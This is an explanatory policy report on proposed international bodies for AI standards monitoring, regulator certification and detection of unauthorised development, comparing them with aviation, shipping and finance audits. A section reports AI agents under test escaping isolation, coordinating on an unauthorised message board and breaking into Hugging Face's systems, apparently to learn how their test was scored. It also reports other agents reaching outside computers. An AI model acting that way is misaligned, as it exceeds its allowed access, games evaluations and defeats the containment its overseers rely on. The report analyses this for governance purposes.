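# International institutions for monitoring AI standards, detecting unauthorised AI development and certifying national regulators

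## Frontier AI, its regulators and the international bodies that exist

Since 2023 researchers, and more recently heads of government, have proposed an international body to oversee how countries control the most advanced artificial intelligence. The proposals differ considerably, but together they give the body three jobs: monitoring whether countries keep to agreed AI standards, certifying the national regulators that apply those standards to companies, and detecting AI development that breaks an agreed limit. All three concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. How feasible the jobs are depends partly on how developers make the models and partly on which regulators and international bodies already exist.

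### Training and compute

A frontier model is a neural network, which here means a very long list of numbers called weights. When someone types a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplying and adding, and turns the result back into words. Training is the search for weights that give good answers. Developers start with random weights, have the network predict the next word fragment (a "token") in a stretch of text, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After repeating this over trillions of tokens, they train the model further on tasks such as programming problems, where software or human raters can score each attempt, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can also connect the finished model to tools that let it run commands and edit files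 over many steps, and people then call it an agent.

All of this is arithmetic, and there is a lot of it. Researchers count it in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per weight to produce the guess and about four more to work out the corrections. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model whose size its developer Meta published, has 405 billion weights and saw about 15.6 trillion tokens in training, which comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

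"Compute" means both this work and the capacity to do it, which comes from specialised chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used, can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, so 16,000 of them need about ten weeks to train a model of that size. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Developers house the chips in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast internal wiring that let thousands of chips work on one job. Including its share of cooling and supporting equipment, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs around 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

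These physical facts explain why so many oversight proposals start from hardware. Nvidia designs most of the chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and each chip must be physically shipped and installed. Software is harder to track. The weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. A new training method may exist only as an idea in a researcher's head. However, a chip count shows how much training is possible but not what the chips were used for. FLOP is also only an indirect measure of ability. As methods improve, developers get the same performance from fewer operations, so a compute threshold (an amount of compute above which a rule applies) gradually stops matching the models its drafters had in mind.

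### Who regulates frontier AI at the end of 2026

The clearest example of a regulator for frontier models is the European Commission's AI Office, which applies the EU's AI Act to companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. The Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and Llama 3.1 used almost four times that amount. Providers of models above the threshold must also notify the Commission and ensure the model's safety and security (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025).

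The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for model providers can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also require a provider to take a model off the market, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

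The Office used the powers within the month. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two batches. One covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers fall short, the Office may evaluate a model itself, but the European Commission describes technical "compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice.

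It is doubtful that the EU AI Office has enough staff to do more than talk. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The member states are further behind. They were supposed to set up their own authorities for other AI systems and notify the Commission of a single point of contact by August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, 高 reported, citing a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A body certifying national regulators would therefore have found many of them unfinished, even in the bloc with the most developed AI law.

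The United States has no national regulator for frontier AI. It has a voluntary federal process under an executive order, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* contrasts with the binding duties in California and the EU. State legislatures have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The trade site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting time to 72 hours for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has a similar law starting at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers,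 starting in 2028. A scheme that certifies countries would have to decide how to treat a country whose rules exist only in some of its states.

The US government can stop a frontier model. In June 2026 a government directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, Biometric Update reported, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, points out that the White House decided both on the suspension and on the later release of the stronger model to about a hundred American institutions. But the government lacks a standing authority with published rules, which is the kind of thing an outside assessor could examine.

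The United States and Britain have done more on testing AI than on regulating it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Few other public bodies can match their technical skill. But developers can legally refuse to take part, and neither institute can forbid a release.

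China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 measures exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public. They therefore largely do not cover models in training or models that a laboratory keeps for its own use, whereas the EU's duty to notify begins while a developer is still building the model.

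Most countries have no authority with legal duties over frontier models, and many have no frontier developer for one to supervise. Russia has had an AI law since 1 September 2026, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. Australia has announced safety duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them but has set no date for the legislation, if a brief item carried alongside EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) is right. A regulator must exist before it can be certified, so much of the world would first have to create one or decide that a country without frontier developers or large data centres does not need one.

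### What the international bodies may do

The United Nations has two new institutions for AI, both with narrow mandates. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence. IT-Online reported that its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and that its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In the 2025 resolution that created the panel, the General Assembly asked for summaries that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and limited the panel to non-military matters. This mandate gives the panel no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in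 capabilities. It also warns that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late for governments to act.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting in which every government has an equal seat. It first convened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its second session, in New York in May 2027, will use the panel's next annual report as an input. According to IT-Online, in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the first session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help in acquiring AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups ranked safety first. This difference will matter for any body with inspectors. A UN-promoted network of training and cooperation centres, which serves the same demand for capacity, was established in Geneva the day before the session opened (Shanghai government, *UN-promoted global AI network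 established in Geneva*, 2026).

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), an older part of the UN system, writes technical standards. One of its study groups increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year, and in July 2026 the ITU launched a group on identity and trust for agents with the backing of 54 governments. Biometric Update rightly notes that a standard can specify how an agent must identify itself and what records it must leave, but somebody else has to decide who must follow the standard, who checks and what happens after a failure.

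Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, launched a network for the national testing institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests. The network has no powers of its own over companies, and neither do most of its members.

The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 and will host in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). None of the 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union (The Business Times, *Waico*). By November there were 38 founding members. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November that China had been the first to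 ratify the agreement and was still working to bring the organisation into operation (第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Клерк.ру gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but also as the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so the treaty itself may not yet be in force.

The functions of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as member governments and regional bodies have described them so far, are cooperative. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source software. Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reproduces the Kazakh government's summary of the draft, which adds common approaches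 to governance and limits the organisation to civilian purposes. None of these accounts mentions inspecting companies or certifying countries. The organisation could later start checking whether members keep to the standards it harmonises, but its members would first have to agree to that.

Accascina wrote in July 2026 that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and that is still true of the global bodies in December. He exaggerates slightly when he implies that only two countries benefited from pre-release testing, since other members of the institutes' network test models too. The one real exception to his main point is a regional body, the EU's AI Office, which acts for 27 states and can compel evidence from an American or Chinese company. Its authority comes from EU law and the EU market's importance to companies, and it does not certify other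 countries' AI regulators.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Many of the proposals from the autumn of 2026 cite a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated independently and reported in August that some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main aim was to find out how the test was being scored. The UN panel called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control over AI, Biometric Update reported. Because it happened before the systems reached any customer, a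 rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would have come too late. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported. By September, when the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal for control of frontier models, other cases had emerged. Australia's prime minister confirmed that month that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health-statistics portal, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. Anthropic separately disclosed that systems under evaluation had reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access.

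## The functions proposed for an international AI body

International oversight of AI involves at least eight different jobs, and most existing organisations do only a few of them. Politicians who call for an international AI agency often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants.

| Function | What the body does | Closest existing example |
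|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Writes rules or methods for countries or developers to follow | International Telecommunication Union |
| Monitoring | Collects information over time on whether countries or companies keep the standards | Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering |
| Certifying regulators | Formally finds that a country's rules and regulator meet the standard | International Civil Aviation Organization, through its audits of governments |
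| Inspecting | Sends people or instruments into a known company or site | IAEA, at declared nuclear plants |
| Searching | Looks for undeclared sites, meaning data centres or stores of chips that someone should have reported | The nuclear test-ban organisation's sensor network, which listens for secret tests |
| Collecting incident reports | Receives accounts of accidents and passes on warnings | IAEA, under a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents |
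| Building capacity | Gives poorer states training, staff or equipment | The UN-promoted network of AI training centres |
| Enforcing | Imposes a cost on whoever breaks the rules | UN Security Council, through sanctions |

A certifier examines a government's laws, the powers and staff of its regulator, and perhaps a sample of that regulator's decisions, while an inspector examines a company or a building. A country can deserve its certificate even if one of its developers is breaking the rules, just as a country with a competent tax authority still has tax evaders. Monitoring is continuous and can rely on what countries report about themselves, whereas a certificate records a judgement made on a particular date.

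A search, unlike an inspection, does not start from a list of sites, so it is harder to interpret when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a hidden data centre, and a search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5 per cent. Diplomats tend to use "verification" for both inspection and search. The word means gathering evidence that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement.

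A body can hold one of these functions without the others. The International Telecommunication Union writes standards but does not police compliance with them. The test-ban organisation detects underground explosions but leaves its member states to judge whether they were nuclear tests. The IAEA inspects, but it can only refer a serious violation to the Security Council, which may not act. Some functions depend on others, since a certifier needs a standard and an enforcer needs evidence, but a different organisation can supply either.

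### The institutional types of 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the first overview of the field. It grouped the possible functions into four model institutions. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

One body that Ho and colleagues proposed, a Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to agree on risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The UN's scientific panel now largely fills this role, and its non-prescriptive mandate closely follows the wording that Ho and colleagues recommended borrowing from the climate panel. They also warned that AI has no comparable body of research to draw on (the climate panel's assessment at the time used 14,000 papers), and that broad political representation might make agreement harder.

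An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them, on the model of Gavi, the partnership that funds vaccines for poor countries. Access could be a reward for states that accept regulation, though sharing powerful general-purpose systems could also spread their dangerous uses. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and model access to work on safety together. It might struggle to get model access from companies, and it could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

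The most useful part of Ho and colleagues' paper is a table that matches functions to aims. If governments only want to harmonise their regulations, they thought, common standards and help in applying them are enough, without monitoring compliance. If the aim is to manage rivalry between states, the main functions become monitoring and control over inputs such as chips. For safe development and use, the aim most people have in mind, they marked monitoring as "maybe", expecting it to be needed where states have reasons to undercut each other's rules.

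They also rank forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, countries report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. In the next, an organisation checks whether governments have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. In the most intrusive, inspectors look for large data centres and enter them. Agreement gets harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive. The 2023 paper listed no existing international body that monitored compliance with AI standards, and there is still no global one.

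Their classification puts audits, certificates and licences together under "monitor compliance", without separating checks on governments from checks on companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) centres its proposal on that separation. Its proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries, and certified countries could then restrict trade with uncertified ones.

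Trager and his co-authors compared the IAIO with two popular models, the IAEA and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. International inspectors would play a much smaller part than they do at the IAEA, because national regulators would apply the standards and deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues favoured this arrangement because states with frontier laboratories fear that foreign inspectors could steal secrets, and because a national regulator can react faster to a violation. Enforcement would also differ from the IAEA's, since member states would act through their own trade laws without needing a Security Council vote. CERN is a shared laboratory that regulates nobody, and an AI version might itself produce research with military uses.

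Under the IAIO model, the international body learns about companies mainly from their own governments, so a regulator that protects a national champion would be hard to catch. The proposal partly addresses this by allowing the IAIO to monitor companies directly for states that want it to, but a government with something to hide would presumably decline. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A secret government project of that kind would therefore be outside the IAIO's remit.

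### What the proposals of 2025 and 2026 ask for

Recent proposals focus mainly on standards and incident reports. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), scientists and public figures urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. As of December 2026, governments have no such agreement. In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for containment standards, meaning rules for isolating AI systems, and a registry of incidents, neither of which requires foreign inspectors.

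The appeal that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026 has the most political weight. The launch list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* counts 22 states, but two Finnish leaders signed and the Commission is not a state.) The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which also helped found the rival organisation in Shanghai. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

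The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise. Their boldest request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Ho and colleagues did not list convening as a separate function, but it may be the easiest to agree on because attending a meeting does not bind states to anything. "Enable verification" is vaguer and could mean an inspectorate, or an office that publishes testing methods for others to use. The leaders did not include certification or enforcement.

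The two initiators have not settled on a form either. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers that model, within the UN, but told Politico that he would keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it carries the UN's name, DCNews reported. Støre thought the G7 and G20 were more focused than the UN. Leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up meeting in October, after which experts were to discuss possible international mechanisms (Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*). Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, objected that the appeal has no real power, as Eriksen reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026). That is true of any appeal, but this one also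 does not specify the thresholds at which states would meet.

At the other extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI until it can be made safe, has drafted a treaty. It would require states to ban training above a compute threshold, put large stocks of chips under inspection, look for undeclared ones and act together against violators. Searching and enforcement are essential to this plan because a ban that one country could secretly ignore would put the countries that obey it at a disadvantage. A shared incident registry, by contrast, is still useful if some countries stay out.

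### The case for a body and the alternatives

The argument for an international body usually starts from the fact that harm from AI crosses borders. People can use a model online from almost anywhere, a thief can copy its weights, and a criminal could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where it was designed, as Trager and colleagues pointed out. But the remedy need not be international. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the United States could restrain the leading developers now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer intrusion, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

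Spielkamp is right about the speed, but his remedy fits a world in which a handful of companies build the dangerous systems, and that may change. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, which many companies in many countries could afford.

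Supporters of a body also argue that countries with lax rules will attract risky work. The claim that companies will move abroad is so far more a prediction than an observation. Frontier developers need chips, electricity, capital and specialists, and most of them are still in the United States and China. The EU has also shown that a large market can impose duties on companies wherever they are based. The argument is more convincing when applied to governments, which may hold back from regulating because they fear that a rival will not. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. But a body cannot solve this problem without the leading states, and the United States has been unwilling. In September 2025 the Trump administration rejected calls for a legally binding global oversight body, preferring voluntary frameworks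 (Fast Company, 2025).

The remaining premise, that national regulators cannot check one another, is too strong. They generally have no right of entry abroad, and a rival has little reason to believe their verdicts, but there are exceptions. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases without an international agency. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from American and Chinese developers. But neither arrangement lets Kenya or Singapore find out whether the American or Chinese authorities are doing their job. An international body would mainly help countries that bear the risk but lack the leverage to check for themselves.

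These premises support different functions. If harms cross borders, governments gain from common standards and incident reports even when nobody is cheating. Monitoring and certification are worthwhile only if some governments are likely to neglect their duties. The case for an international inspectorate also assumes that no national inspectorate would be trusted or let in. One can therefore accept the case for an incident registry and reject the case for an AI version of the IAEA.

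An agreement that includes the companies would be faster than a treaty. On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. The companies also agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the Canadian text. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs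 international declaration on AI safety and security*. The French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Companies can make such promises quickly because the penalty for breaking them is small, and the promises don't cover companies that stay out.

A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development with only two signatories. Senior officials from both countries pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September 2026 (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*), and American and Chinese experts published their own plan that month. A bilateral deal is probably the most realistic starting point for limiting the largest training runs. But it would give other countries no say, and it would cover less of the field as training gets cheaper.

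Two papers that share three authors disagree about whether a small group of countries can later grow into a global regime. Ho and colleagues thought clubs of aligned countries make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others afterwards. Trager and colleagues thought a small group could help bring about a broad agreement, because other countries would know the group could go ahead without them. The answer probably depends on whether countries that stay out lose anything, such as access to chips or markets.

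### What each function would have done about the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents illustrates these differences. Incident reporting would most clearly have helped. Meta and Anthropic later revealed that their own models had hacked other organisations during testing. If laboratories had been required to report incidents quickly to a shared registry, each could have checked its own test environments as soon as the first case was reported. Hungary has since proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. But a registry could not have prevented the first break-in, and it depends on the developer noticing and admitting what happened.

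A containment standard specifying how to cut agents off from the internet and from each other might have prevented the incident. But OpenAI had already meant to isolate these agents and failed, so inspectors would also have needed to test whether the isolation worked. A technical team with access to the test environment could have tried to break out of it first, or found the message board the agents were using to communicate. An annual inspection could easily have missed both the weakness in the isolation and the message board.

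A certifier would have noticed that the United States had no national regulator responsible for OpenAI's internal tests. It could have refused a certificate months earlier, which might have pushed Congress to act, but the refusal would not have stopped the test. Routine monitoring would have exposed the same gap, followed by the same delay. Even a certified country with a good regulator could suffer such an accident, because the failure lay in one company's technical set-up.

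Searching for undeclared sites would not have helped, because OpenAI's location was already known. The threshold meetings in the Norwegian and Finnish appeal might not have helped either, because a break-in is not itself a capability threshold, though governments could treat it as evidence that a model had reached one. Capacity-building would matter more after the next attack if the victim is in a country without specialists who can trace the intruder.

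Enforcement is the hardest function to apply to this case. A credible threat of punishment might have made OpenAI more careful. But an international body normally acts against states, and trade restrictions on the United States would be a strange response to one company's poorly isolated test. The fines and prosecutions that Spielkamp wants from national authorities are better suited to an accident like this.

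## How aviation, shipping and finance audit national regulators

International bodies have audited national regulators in other fields for more than 25 years, but nobody has yet certified a national AI regulator. Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed AI organisation on three of these bodies. Two are UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The third, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), has no founding treaty and is a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

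An audit of a state checks whether its government can make companies follow the rules. In aviation, auditors check whether the law gives inspectors access to hangars, whether the authority employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether the faults they report lead to action. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that its audits do not cover airlines or airports. Auditors may talk to some of them, but only to check what the regulator has said.

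### Aviation

ICAO began its audits in 1999, after a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s. Governments lend it many of its auditors. According to a paper ICAO (2025) prepared for its assembly, Canada, China, Saudi Arabia and the United States are among the states that lend staff long-term, and 31 states lend experts for shorter periods.

The auditors work through a fixed list of questions. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes the list in use from 2022 to 2024, which had 790. ICAO sorts them by eight subject areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation, and by eight "critical elements" that any aviation regulator needs. Auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not, and they leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft.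 The overall score is

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 600 satisfactory answers to 750 applicable questions scores 80 per cent. It would score the same whether its 150 failures were outdated manuals or missing inspections, so ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

Each failed question produces a finding, which the state has to correct. The score rises only once ICAO has seen evidence of the correction. ICAO can check new laws and procedures from its headquarters, but it sends a team for anything it cannot judge from documents. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023 and that a team returned in April 2026 to check its corrections. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* gives the new score as 91.45 per cent. The rise is impressive for under three years, but a mission like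 this mainly re-examines what a country failed, so it is much more likely to raise a score than to lower it.

Anyone can look up a country's safety audit scores on ICAO's website. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that by mid-2008 all member states had agreed to the publication of at least some of their results, though this could be as little as a one-page chart. ICAO is more discreet about its separate audits of aviation security and posts serious concerns on a secure portal.

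ICAO declares a "Significant Safety Concern" when a state lets a company use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. The finding concerns the state's oversight, and ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* cautions that it does not necessarily mean a particular airline is deficient. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns were open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One dated from 2018. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but other governments can ban airlines from their airspace. The European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) reports that the EU had banned 100 airlines from 15 countries because their national authorities supervised them badly.

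ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average score had reached 69 per cent in 2025. The averages for the eight critical elements, which cover the 159 states with data for the decade, are more informative than the overall average.

| What the auditors look for | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| An authority with clear duties, money and staff | 60.8 | 72.6 |
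| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The scores for laws, staff and tools (the upper five rows) rose by 9.6 points on average, while those for how the authority uses them (the lower three) rose by only 3.7. Governments seem to find it easier to write rules and train inspectors than to get problems fixed.

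The audits are also slow. ICAO carried out 42 between 2022 and 2024, six of them limited in scope, and at that rate it would need almost 14 years to audit all 193 members. Governments postponed seven visits in 2025, when ICAO completed 20 activities of all kinds, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Auditors recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. The programme's new deputy director told the newsletter that ICAO should explore time limits for old audit results, which currently have none.

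### Audit scores and accidents

Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the audits began, though it is unclear how much the audits contributed. Scheduled airlines had four fatal accidents in 2025, on about 38 million flights. ICAO suggests that the audits helped by comparing the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the much larger number there would have been if the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years had continued as traffic grew. But ICAO has no group of unaudited countries to compare with, aircraft and navigation equipment improved in the same years, and ICAO itself credits a mixture of causes.

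Comparisons between countries are somewhat better evidence. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) cites a correlation between audit scores and accident rates, but it also shows that states with more air traffic tend to score higher. An earlier ICAO analysis, described in AeroSafety World (2007), linked accident rates to weak oversight by region, but there are only a handful of regions, and they differ in wealth, terrain and the age of their aircraft. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) compared individual states using negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are usually low but occasionally very high, such as deaths in air crashes. It found a relationship between a state's compliance with international standards and its fatalities, but fatality rates were also associated with national income and population.

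A rival explanation is that well-run countries do most things more safely. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) reports that road deaths, deaths at work and airline safety are strongly correlated across countries, and that corruption and education each help predict all three. ICAO does not audit roads or factories. Countries with effective governments also score better on ICAO's audits, so honest and well-educated officials may produce both good audit scores and safe flights.

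Accident investigations provide more direct evidence about oversight. IATA, the airlines' association, cited deficient state oversight as a contributing factor in 33 per cent of accidents over five years, according to an AeroSafety World article on IATA's 2017 safety review. But accident counts cannot show how common the same deficiencies are in countries that had no accidents.

ICAO has also compared successive audits of the same states. Of 89 repeat audits, 50 produced a higher score, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 produced a lower one, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes the net gain of 4.9 points as a sign that the programme works. It may be, but states that did unusually badly the first time would tend to do better the next time anyway, and a higher score does not necessarily mean greater safety. The size of the losses deserves more attention than ICAO gives it, because a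 regulator can deteriorate considerably between two audits. A certificate without an expiry date would therefore soon become misleading.

The audits probably help a little, but nobody has separated their effect from other causes. A stronger study would compare accident rates in states that ICAO audited early with those in states it audited late. Even that study might not detect an effect, because fatal accidents are now so rare that most countries would have none in either period.

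### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) made audits of its member states compulsory in 2016. Member governments nominate auditors, and the IMO assembles each team from countries other than the one being audited. The team checks the state against the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, which sets out a state's duties as a flag state for ships on its register, as a port state that receives foreign ships, and as a coastal state. Each member is audited every nine years and must act on the findings, according to Shipping Australia (2026).

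The auditors record findings and observations rather than a percentage. The state responds with a plan of corrections, and the IMO pools the results without naming countries. For example, IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* used 68 audits from 2016 to 2019 to identify five areas in which states repeatedly fell short and four main root causes. The pooled results help in deciding what training to offer, but a shipowner or foreign government can't use them to tell whether a particular state has improved.

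The discretion may have helped participation. IIMS's *IMO concludes first mandatory audit cycle covering 168 Member States* reports that the first cycle reached 168 states, or 94 per cent of the membership. In the second cycle the IMO will give priority to riskier states and monitor them between audits, according to Ship Management International's *IMO Member State Audit Scheme moves toward more dynamic second cycle*. ICAO made a similar change in 2013. Both bodies had found that occasional audits were not enough.

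Shipping also has a check independent of the audits. Port inspectors can board foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, and regional groups of port authorities publish detention rates for each flag state. If a state's ships keep failing inspections abroad, its regulator is weak, whatever the auditors concluded. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for one country's testing institute to evaluate models that another country's regulator has passed.

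### Finance, and the difference between laws and results

The FATF has done the most to measure the gap that the aviation scores suggest. It calls its audits mutual evaluations because members examine one another. A typical team includes lawyers, financial supervisors and police or prosecutors from several governments, supported by the FATF's secretariat. The team studies the country's laws, spends two weeks or more interviewing officials and bankers, and drafts a report. The country can dispute the draft before all the members debate it, adopt it and publish it in full. Affiliated regional bodies evaluate countries outside the FATF by the same method, so the system covers about 200 jurisdictions.

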